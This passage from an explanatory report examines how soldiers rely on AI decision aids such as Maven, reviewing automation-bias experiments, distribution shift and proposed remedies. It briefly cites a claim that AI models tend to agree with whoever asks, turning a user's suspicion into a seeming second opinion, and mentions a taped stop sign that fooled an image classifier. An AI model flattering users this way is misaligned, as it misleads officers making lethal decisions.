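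In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections were on 3 November, and the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committees within 30 days of completing it. A Pentagon official still called the investigation "ongoing" in October, so the 30 days would not have begun by then.

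## What do experiments show about how soldiers treat AI advice?

In an experiment, West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an AI about half as often as civilians of similar age and education. Nobody can make such a comparison for the Minab strike, because no public record shows what Centcom's staff thought of the target before Maven recommended it.

### The West Point experiment

The cadets took part in the study by Kahn and colleagues that questions, in a footnote, the reports of seconds-long reviews in Gaza. The researchers describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. To make the groups similar, they kept only people who were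 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shapes of its wings, wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In the first five test rounds, participants could still see enough to work out the right answer from a guide. In the five harder rounds that followed, one of the three features was completely hidden.

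After most answers, participants received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers said that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, however they had described the adviser.

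Cadets changed their answers after 14 per cent of the advice they received, compared with 23 per cent for the public. Those figures are from the study's summary tables, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent for what seems to be the same measure. In both versions, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. By the lower set of figures, they switched 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Neither factor affected the young civilians. Outside the experiment, giving more weight to well-tested advisers would be a good habit, provided that people are truthful about how well an aid has been tested.

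### How often wrong advice misled people

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, since participants could check those answers for themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer the AI had given | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
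| Did not switch to a right answer the AI had given | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The study's main figures for following wrong advice are 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for the public, but they understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four-ninths of all rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 524 easier rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the table. The advice would have been wrong in about 258 of the 516, and cadets followed wrong advice in 20, or 7.8 per cent of the 258. The same calculation for the public gives 18 per cent.

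Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to only the rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong, adjusting for participants' age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. They estimated that wrong advice misled cadets in 8.3 per cent of these rounds and members of the public in 18.2 per cent, with margins of error that do not overlap.

### Why keeping an answer need not show distrust

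Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

However, these totals have the same problem. If the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, the cadets failed to follow it in 229 of those, or 89 per cent. For the public the figure is 90 per cent. It is hard to believe that people who mostly thought well of AI refused its correct advice so often.

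More likely, the study counts people as following advice only if they switch to it. A cadet who correctly calls an aircraft friendly and keeps her answer after the AI agrees may therefore count as averse to algorithms. According to its text, the study used only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals are about twice as large as that would allow.

The groups could therefore differ greatly despite their similar rates. During practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets accepted about half of the corrections they needed and the public about a fifth. These estimates are rough because nobody has published the accuracy of those first answers, but the researchers could check them from their data.

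Someone who keeps her answer after hearing the AI disagree may do so because she had a clear view of the tail, not because she distrusts AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

### Were the cadets well calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets better calibrated than the public. Whether they were depends on how good the advice was. Suppose an officer is right with probability $s$ and an aid with probability $r$ on a question with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the aid is

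$$\frac{r(1-s)}{r(1-s)+s(1-r)}.$$

The AI in the experiment was right half the time, no better than chance. When it disagrees with someone who is right 77 per cent of the time, it is right in only 23 per cent of cases, so that person should usually keep their own answer. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time would be right in 73 per cent of their disagreements, and the person should usually accept its answer.

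Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so cadets who switched in 14 per cent of rounds switched in about 28 per cent of disagreements. This caution served them well when the advice was worthless. If they switched in the same share of disagreements with the aid that was 90 per cent accurate, whether or not it was right, their accuracy would rise from 77 to only 81 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if they always followed its advice.

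With a good aid, the same behaviour would be disuse. The cadets might have switched more often if they had seen a good aid at work, but the experiment did not include one. It shows that they resist bad advice better than civilians do, but not whether they accept good advice, which calibrated reliance also requires.

### Why cadets might differ from civilians

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the result, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets did score higher on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.25 for the public.

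But in the statistical model, people with more AI background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, and neither were people who had done well during practice. Being at West Point was the only factor that clearly mattered, so the cause may be something else about cadets, such as how the academy selects them or how much confidence it gives them in their own decisions.

Skill may still be part of the explanation. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five questions with two possible answers each are a crude test of skill.

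The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the aircraft task does not depend on technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is sound, but the second is more doubtful. Many people used chatbots for the first time during those years, and those who noticed made-up facts in the answers may have become more wary of AI.

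The cadets were also in no danger. They earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly, and typically finished in 12 minutes. A tired officer with a commander waiting for targets might behave differently. Because the cadets worked alone, the experiment couldn't detect over-reliance that comes from orders. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services.

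The experiment could test only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants had no chance to reconsider when no advice came, so the researchers could not see whether people relax when a system gives no advice, which can lead to errors of omission. Some Centcom staff reportedly made an error of this second kind before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence. A cadet who is good at rejecting wrong advice might still have made the same mistake.

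### Is a little knowledge of AI dangerous?

The 702 civilians came from a larger survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They based this prediction on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

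The results roughly followed that pattern. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least AI background switched their answers 20 per cent of the time after getting the AI's advice. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The pattern was strongest for familiarity, measured by how much people had heard or read about AI. As familiarity increased, the rate rose from 19 to 29 per cent and then fell to 22.

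The rise is better supported than the fall. Very few of the roughly 9,000 people scored near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The curve reaches 16 per cent only at a score of 1, according to the study's published coefficients, and nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the estimate would be about 19 per cent, only slightly lower than for people with no background.

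Switching answers is also not always a sign of automation bias, because some switches correct a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn also report the share of switches that were corrections, which is a closer measure of good judgment. Among people who had done badly during practice, that share was about half for those with little AI background and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. Knowing more about AI may therefore help people choose when to listen to it, even if it has little effect on how often they listen.

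Kahn and colleagues think West Point cadets are further along this curve than civilians and so closer to good calibration. This depends on where the curve peaks. The simple averages peak at a score of about 0.2, near the average for the whole survey, which would put the cadets well past the peak. The fitted model's coefficients put the peak at about 0.4, almost exactly the cadets' average, although the two studies weight the index differently. If the model is right, the cadets had the amount of AI background at which people switch most, and something else made them cautious.

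A short course on AI might make sceptics trust the software without teaching them when it fails. The survey gives some reason for this worry, but it compared different people and did not train anyone. People who follow AI news may have liked technology before they learned anything about AI. To find out what a course does, an army would have to test the same officers before and after it, giving them both right and wrong advice.

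### Random advice about whether to kill

Other experiments have found much more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play a drone operator. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

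The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision about whether to kill in 62 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

This made them much less accurate. University participants' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 54 per cent of the time. The online group's accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. By the formula above, when a random adviser contradicts someone who is right 65 per cent of the time, the adviser is right only 35 per cent of the time.

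The 67 per cent figure can't be compared directly with the cadets' 3.9 per cent, because the first is a share of disagreements, while the second is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice and counts only switches to wrong answers. The next table puts the studies on the same basis. Its first two rows include advice from human analysts and are based on the assumption that people switched only when the adviser disagreed.

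| Participants | Changed their identification, all advised rounds | Changed it, when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 14% | About 28% |
| Public in nine countries | 23% | About 46% |
| Holbrook, university | About 30% | 58% |
| Holbrook, online | About 35% | 67% |

The remaining gap is large, and differences between the tasks probably explain much of it. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants who doubted the advice could compare what they had seen with a guide, but in the drone task the symbol was gone and they had only their memory. The university group's confidence in their first answers averaged 55 out of 100. It averaged 49 among those who then deferred to the robot and 66 among those who kept their answers.

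Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because people in Horowitz and Kahn's survey switched only about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The robot may also have been more persuasive, since participants in the second experiment rated it better at the task than themselves. Its human appearance was not the main reason for its influence, because a talkative humanoid robot had only slightly more influence than a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

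The civilians in the aircraft task deferred more often than the cadets did, which suggests that cadets would have resisted the robot better than Holbrook's participants. This is a guess, because nobody has given cadets the drone task. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures and recommend repeating the work with military personnel.

Soldiers can check AI advice for themselves in some tasks but not in others. An analyst who sees a yellow box around a truck in Maven can zoom in to check, much as a cadet could compare an aircraft with the guide. A commander who receives a name and a score has no independent view of the man, and so is closer to the drone operator. The cadets' results are therefore more reassuring about the analyst than about the commander.

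Both experiments probably understate how much people follow advice at work, because participants had to answer before they saw any, whereas Maven's users often see the box first. In the Fort Sill experiments, participants who saw the program's answer before giving their own were more prone to misuse than disuse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Either would slow a targeting cell, which matters most when the target can move.

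### What officers say they trust

Surveys of experienced officers about AI mostly measure attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many of the country's future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the technology's purpose, its precision and how many civilians died. This method, called a conjoint survey, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects trust.

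Officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering average trust to 0.47 in the worst case. Officers also trusted regulated systems more. Whether America's adversaries had the same technology made no clear difference.

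These preferences are sensible, and they count against the idea that senior officers are uncritical enthusiasts. Lushenko goes further and says they contradict claims that service members defer to machines without question. The survey cannot show this, because it gave the officers no recommendation to accept or reject. It also gave them information they would not have in a war. An officer can easily say she distrusts a system after reading that it killed 200 civilians, but she would not know the death toll when deciding whether to approve a strike.

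Stated trust in AI may reveal little about behaviour. The West Point cadets' average score for trust in AI was 0.61, almost the same as the public's 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, called it a serious problem that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them.

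The sample was small too. In an article for Brookings about what appears to be the same survey, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses and describes the officers as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. The survey is better evidence of what might make such officers willing to adopt an AI system than of whether they would question it when tired and on duty.

### Three months with an AI adviser

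Most experiments last less than an hour, while a staff officer may work with the same software for years. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) ran a longer study, assigning 62 American military cadets to work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months during a military strategy course. The adviser helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats in a simulated command centre.

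At the end, the cadets faced a dilemma about a war in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians. They chose among five options, from saving all the civilians to saving all the soldiers. Saving all the soldiers meant the fewest deaths overall, about four million instead of six. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, and the cadets chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead, and the cadets chose a third time.

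About half the cadets in each group changed their choice after the first recommendation (20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human). Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second recommendation, and 16 returned to their original choice. The robot was about as persuasive as the human, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points.

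The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the result cannot show misuse. A cadet who changed her mind may have deferred to the adviser, or the adviser may have raised a consideration she had missed. Some cadets might also have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again, and no group chose again without advice. All the cadets heard the recommendations in the same order, so it is hard to tell whether the second was more persuasive or just more recent.

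This dilemma resembles military planning more than the aircraft task does. A language model that drafts a plan might recommend a faster route that passes through a town. An officer can check whether the bridge on that route will carry a tank, but there may be no fact that settles how much danger to the town is acceptable. None of these experiments tested serving military staff with such a tool. A useful trial would have officers write their own plan, then give them a draft with a known mistake, such as a route over a bridge that is too weak for tanks, and record whether they find it.

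## What changes when the aid learns from data instead of following rules?

The researchers told the West Point cadets that some of the advice came from an AI, but no machine-learning system advised them. Soldiers rarely see an aid's code, so they judge it by its output and by what others say about it. Learning from data therefore affects how soldiers treat an aid mainly by changing what they can notice about it. The table compares typical older and newer aids on six features, though every row has exceptions.

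| Feature | Typical older aid | Typical machine-learning aid | Likely effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Frozen screen or missing record | Plausible wrong answer | More misuse |
| Reason for an output | A rule that engineers can find | No single rule | Disuse where the aid is optional, misuse where it is not |
| Time to check | Often minutes | Seconds for an image, hours for a person's profile | More misuse where checks are slow |
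| Stability | Same rules until someone rewrites them | Accuracy varies with terrain, weather and retraining | Misuse after conditions get worse, disuse after they improve |
| Interface | Often awkward | Often fluent | Less disuse, more misuse |
| Job | Often warns of a threat | Often nominates a target | More misuse where superiors reward output |

### Plausible mistakes and missing reasons

Analysts could not overlook a frozen DCGS-A workstation, but a machine-learning detector that mistakes a rock for a truck draws the same box it would draw around a real truck. Such mistakes make misuse more likely, because nothing prompts the user to look again. The effect depends, however, on whether the user can check the output herself. The special operators in Somalia could compare Maven's boxes with the drone video, which may be why they disconnected it so quickly.

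*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of how people work with AI. In one of them, users had more trouble spotting targets the AI had missed than spotting its false alarms.

The lack of a traceable rule can lead to either disuse or misuse. An F-35 maintainer could overrule ALIS with some confidence because she knew it had grounded the jet over a missing record. An officer cannot trace a high Lavender score to a single reason like this, because the score combines many patterns in a person's data. Thom Hawkins, an Army project officer who works on AI decision aids, writes for West Point's Modern War Institute that people who cannot follow a system either reject it or trust it and stop second-guessing it. They can reject it more easily when they have another way to do the job. If their orders require the aid, or they have no time for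 anything else, they will probably accept what it produces.

An officer can check a box drawn around a truck in a few seconds, but she may need hours to check whether a man belongs to an armed group. If she asks a language model to summarise 200 pages of reports, she can fully check the summary only by reading all 200 pages, which is the work she wanted to avoid. She may decide the tool saves her no time and stop using it, but if she is busy she will more likely skip the check.

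### Fluent software that nominates targets

People avoided DCGS-A because its interface was awkward, whereas Maven's users can ask questions in ordinary language. CSIS also describes an algorithm in Maven that proposes and ranks the weapons available for a strike. Such features reduce disuse, but because a language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its correct ones, they can also encourage misuse.

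An aid that learns from data may also agree too readily with its user. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson says that algorithms tend to agree with the person asking the question. An officer who suspects that a building is a headquarters might ask the model, get back a better-worded version of her own suspicion, and count it as a second opinion.

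Simpler displays can also discourage checking. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who saw one overall score for each candidate checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. But their decisions were no worse, so less checking does not always do harm.

Patriot and ALIS warned their users of danger, while Lavender nominated people as targets. A crew that ignores a real missile warning may die, so it has a strong reason to act on one in an emergency, even if false alarms have made it sceptical at other times. An officer who refuses a nominated target usually faces no such danger, which should make refusal easier. But she rarely learns that a target she accepted was wrong, and if her superiors count targets, refusing one may hurt her career.

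This last difference doesn't depend on whether a system learns from data, because rule-based and machine-learning systems can both nominate targets or warn of missiles. Patriot and Lavender do different jobs as well as using different kinds of software, so a comparison between them reflects both differences.

### A desert detector over snow

Distribution shift occurs when the cases a machine-learning system meets in use differ from those in its training data. To train a tank detector, developers show it labelled images and adjust its parameters $\theta$ until the average error

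$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

is small. Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its correct label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the detector's answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong one. If all $n$ images show desert, a small average error is good evidence of how the detector will perform on more images of that desert. It is very weak evidence of how it will perform over snow.

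In the desert training images, most tanks might be dark shapes with sharp shadows on pale sand. The detector may learn to depend on the shadows, although nobody programmed it to. In a northern winter, cloud removes the shadows and snow covers the hulls. A dark clump of trees on white ground may then look more like the tanks in the training images than a real tank does.

Suppose the detector scans 2,000 objects in each place, and 100 of them are tanks.

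| | Desert | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks found | 90 | 30 |
| Other objects wrongly marked | 19 | 57 |
| Boxes on the screen | 109 | 87 |
| Share of boxes that are right | 83% | 34% |
| Tanks missed | 10 | 70 |

When an officer moves from the desert to the snow, the detector draws 87 boxes instead of 109, and nothing looks broken. Her trust was justified in the desert, but relying on the detector in the snow would be misuse. A confidence score might not warn her, even if boxes marked "90 per cent" were right nine times in ten in the desert, because the detector calculates its scores from the same learned features that mislead it over snow.

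She could discover the false alarms fairly easily. If she checked ten boxes over snow, the chance that eight or more were right would be less than 1 per cent. The missed tanks would take longer to discover, because she would have to check about 27 unmarked objects to find each one.

A unit can also trust a detector too little. If it first tries the detector over snow, it may disconnect it and never try it again in the desert, which would be disuse. Trust can also be too low when a detector moves to a place with few civilians. Manson describes an argument that, in a war with China, American commanders could accept less precise algorithms at sea because civilian ships would have had time to leave.

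Something like the desert example happened to Maven. Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation attributes this to training imagery from the American war in Afghanistan. Maven has used many separate models, and the earliest were trained on footage from Somalia, but imagery from either country would have had little in common with a Ukrainian winter. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, the algorithms also struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images.

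The Americans gathered new satellite images and asked technology companies for better algorithms, some of which the companies retrained overnight. They could respond so quickly partly because the snow in Ukraine was obvious. A subtler change, such as a new kind of camouflage net, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Retraining also makes some of an officer's experience out of date. Suppose she checks 20 of a detector's boxes a day. If the detector is right 80 per cent of the time, she needs about 200 checks, or ten days, to estimate its accuracy to within six percentage points. If developers retrain it every week, each version will be replaced before she has done enough checks.

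A change of supplier can have the same effect. When the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude, CSIS found it unclear which company's language model would replace it in Maven. The new model might make different mistakes in the same window. Kraus reports that after Google's contract ended in 2019, another company maintained Google's early vision algorithms for Maven until Apple bought that company in early 2020.

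### Why the old lessons might still apply

The older record may apply to AI because people respond to how reliable an aid seems, how busy they are and whether anyone will hold them responsible, regardless of what software it runs. The operators in Somalia rejected a detector that seemed useless, much as analysts rejected DCGS-A. The studies in Romeo and Conti's review link over-reliance on AI to workload, time pressure and answers that are hard to verify. Earlier reviews had linked the same three factors to over-reliance on older automation.

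People also take more risks with equipment they believe to be safe. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) gives the example of drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front. It also discusses the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Boeing trusted the software partly because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable. The software was not AI, so over-trust evidently does not require machine learning.

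The evidence about responsibility is weaker. In the hiring experiment, telling people they were responsible for the decision did not make them check significantly more. But reading a sentence in an experiment's instructions is very different from having a commander review every strike, so the result is weak evidence of how real accountability would affect checking.

Calling an aid "AI" may also affect how much people rely on it. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 45 people worked with a teammate on reconnaissance photographs. People carried trust from one AI to the next, which they do not usually do with human teammates. If soldiers do the same, an officer's experience with a chatbot at home could affect how she treats a targeting tool, even if the two share almost no technology.

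The similarities suggest that the same causes will affect how much soldiers rely on new aids, but not that soldiers will reject or over-trust them as often as they did the old ones. An officer could sensibly abandon a program that crashes every day and still trust a detector too much because its mistakes look plausible.

### Why users might not learn where the limits are

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that machine learning differs fundamentally from earlier military automation. Aegis and Patriot ran on if-then rules, so engineers could work out why an input produced a particular output. A machine-learning system has no such rules, and its performance can fall without warning when conditions change.

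When an aid learns from data, soldiers may find it harder to learn from its mistakes. An F-35 maintainer who discovered that ALIS grounded jets over missing records could still use that lesson a month later, because the rule hadn't changed. An officer who sees a trained detector miss a tank covered in snow doesn't know whether it would also miss one covered in mud.

An enemy can make this worse by looking for mistakes that no person would make. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites researchers who got an image classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting pieces of tape on it. A driver would see a stop sign with tape on it and have no reason to expect the classifier to mislabel it.

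But users often learned less about the older systems' limits than this argument implies. Engineers could trace Patriot's mistakes, but the crews could not, and their training had left out the mistakes that were already known. Users of ALIS learned its limits because its mistakes were frequent, visible and usually harmless, whereas Patriot's most serious mistakes were rare and happened too fast for anyone to learn from them in time.

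Users can also learn some of the limits of a machine-learning system. The operators in Somalia eventually did, but they could watch the video and had time to experiment. The argument that lessons from older automation do not apply to AI is therefore most convincing for systems that change often, work in unfamiliar places or give answers that users cannot check.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. It cites research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation. Five seconds might be enough to notice that the system has drawn a box around a rock, but it would not have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they needed better information.

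### Does the way the military buys software matter more?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that people who argue about the type of software overlook how the military acquires it. In *Machine Failing*, he blames several accidents on "waterfall" development, in which a contractor finalizes the requirements, then designs and builds the software. Operators test it only near the end, when major changes are expensive. As a result, confusing interfaces remain, developers don't learn how soldiers will actually use the system, and known faults go unrepaired.

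A Patriot failure in 1991 shows how this can happen. The system's clock lost precision when the computer ran for a long time, so a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

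Ding also finds a design failure behind the *Vincennes* shootdown. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on Aegis who had served in the Vietnam War, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His company left this out, so sailors had to work it out by comparing altitude readings. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then held one meeting of a few hours.

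In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died. Crews had regularly disabled the ship's touch-screen steering to avoid turning the rudder by accident. The captain preferred to run the navigation system in backup mode, partly because he didn't understand some of its automated functions. This workaround removed safeguards and contributed to confusion over who was steering, which helped cause the collision.

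Ding contrasts his other cases with software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights out of Kabul in 2021. The Air Force's own software team, Kessel Run, had developed the program with frequent feedback from users. When the program had trouble handling the number of flights, the team fixed it within 12 hours, while liaison officers relayed what users needed. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a mistake would have had different consequences than in his other cases.

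He concludes that lessons from older software apply directly to AI, though he accepts that AI brings some new risks. His cases are three accidents with waterfall development and one success without it. They include no successful waterfall project and no failed iterative one, so they cannot show how much difference the development approach makes.

The history of Maven gives his argument some support. Project Maven sent the operators in Somalia a detector to meet a deadline, whereas the 18th Airborne Corps helped shape the Maven Smart System through its exercises. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes the exercises as operational tests that progressed from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets. Both efforts used machine learning, but users took up the system much more readily when they had closer contact with its developers. But the algorithms had also improved by then,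 and the newer platform offered a useful map.

DCGS-A fits too, since its users were still struggling with the interface years after the Pentagon had approved the system. ALIS fits less well, because early feedback could have exposed the missing parts records, but somebody still had to make suppliers send them. The way the military bought its software also cannot explain why the Army relied more on automatic operation with Patriot than the Navy did with Aegis, because Ding says both systems were developed using the waterfall method.

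Ding's argument is less helpful for predicting misuse. Users complain about software that crashes or slows them down, so listening to them should reduce disuse. They are less likely to complain about a wrong target that they never discover, and developers don't consult the people harmed by the strike. Maven had years of user feedback before the Minab strike, yet some Centcom staff still expected it to flag stale intelligence. Developers might have discovered this expectation by asking staff what they thought the software checked, not just whether they liked it.

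Ding favours frequent updates, but when the software learns from data, an update that fixes a fault users reported may also change the mistakes they had learned to expect. An army that updates a detector every week would need to tell its officers what had changed, preferably with examples of targets that the new version gets wrong.

### Do explanations, confidence scores and training help?

A common proposal is to have the aid explain its output, for example with a heatmap showing which parts of an image most influenced the result or a list of the factors behind a score. In a study of 92 radiologists that Romeo and Conti describe, heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists probably looked at the highlighted area and neglected the rest of the image. In other studies, simple explanations were misleading and complex ones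 took too much effort to process.

Explanations can still be worth having. Vered, Livni and colleagues found in *The effects of explanations on automation bias* that explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, but they saved time and often improved accuracy. But in targeting, a small gain in average accuracy may not make up for more wrong strikes.

In the most encouraging study, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions, especially when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use, probably because a good explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. By this reasoning, showing the date of the latest satellite image beside a target would help an officer more than listing the software's reasons for ranking the target highly.

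The evidence on confidence scores is thin. Several of the studies that Romeo and Conti cite in favour of showing uncertainty only propose it as a remedy. A score also has to be accurate in the conditions where soldiers use it, and distribution shift makes that difficult. Feedback about people's own trust may not help either. In a simulation of unmanned vehicles, it did not help 160 undergraduates recognise wrong recommendations. Feedback on an aid's accuracy, however, had reduced disuse in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments.

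Training seems more promising, particularly training in the task itself. When researchers gave 40 students knowledge about lending, the students relied less on an AI's wrong loan advice. In the hiring experiment, warning people that the system could make mistakes led them to check more. Romeo and Conti also conclude that knowing more about AI leads to appropriate reliance, but they depend heavily on Horowitz and Kahn's survey, which had very few people at the top of its scale.

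The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also affects how much they rely on it. In another study, people who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Explanations raised people's confidence without correcting either first impression. A course that opens with a polished demonstration of Maven could therefore encourage misuse, while one that opens with its worst failures could encourage disuse.

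Romeo and Conti's review may make the remedies look worse than they are. It included only studies on automation bias or over-reliance, so it would miss most evidence that explanations lead people to accept good advice they would otherwise reject. It also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on this subject.

Making people think before they see the advice has better support. In an experiment with 199 participants, an AI suggested ingredient substitutes for meals. Some participants had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations or uncertainty estimates did, and participants performed about as well with them when the AI was right. But participants trusted and liked these designs less because they took more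 effort. Developers who only asked soldiers which version they preferred would probably remove the feature that helped the soldiers most. They would do better to plant some wrong recommendations in each version and count how many the soldiers catch.
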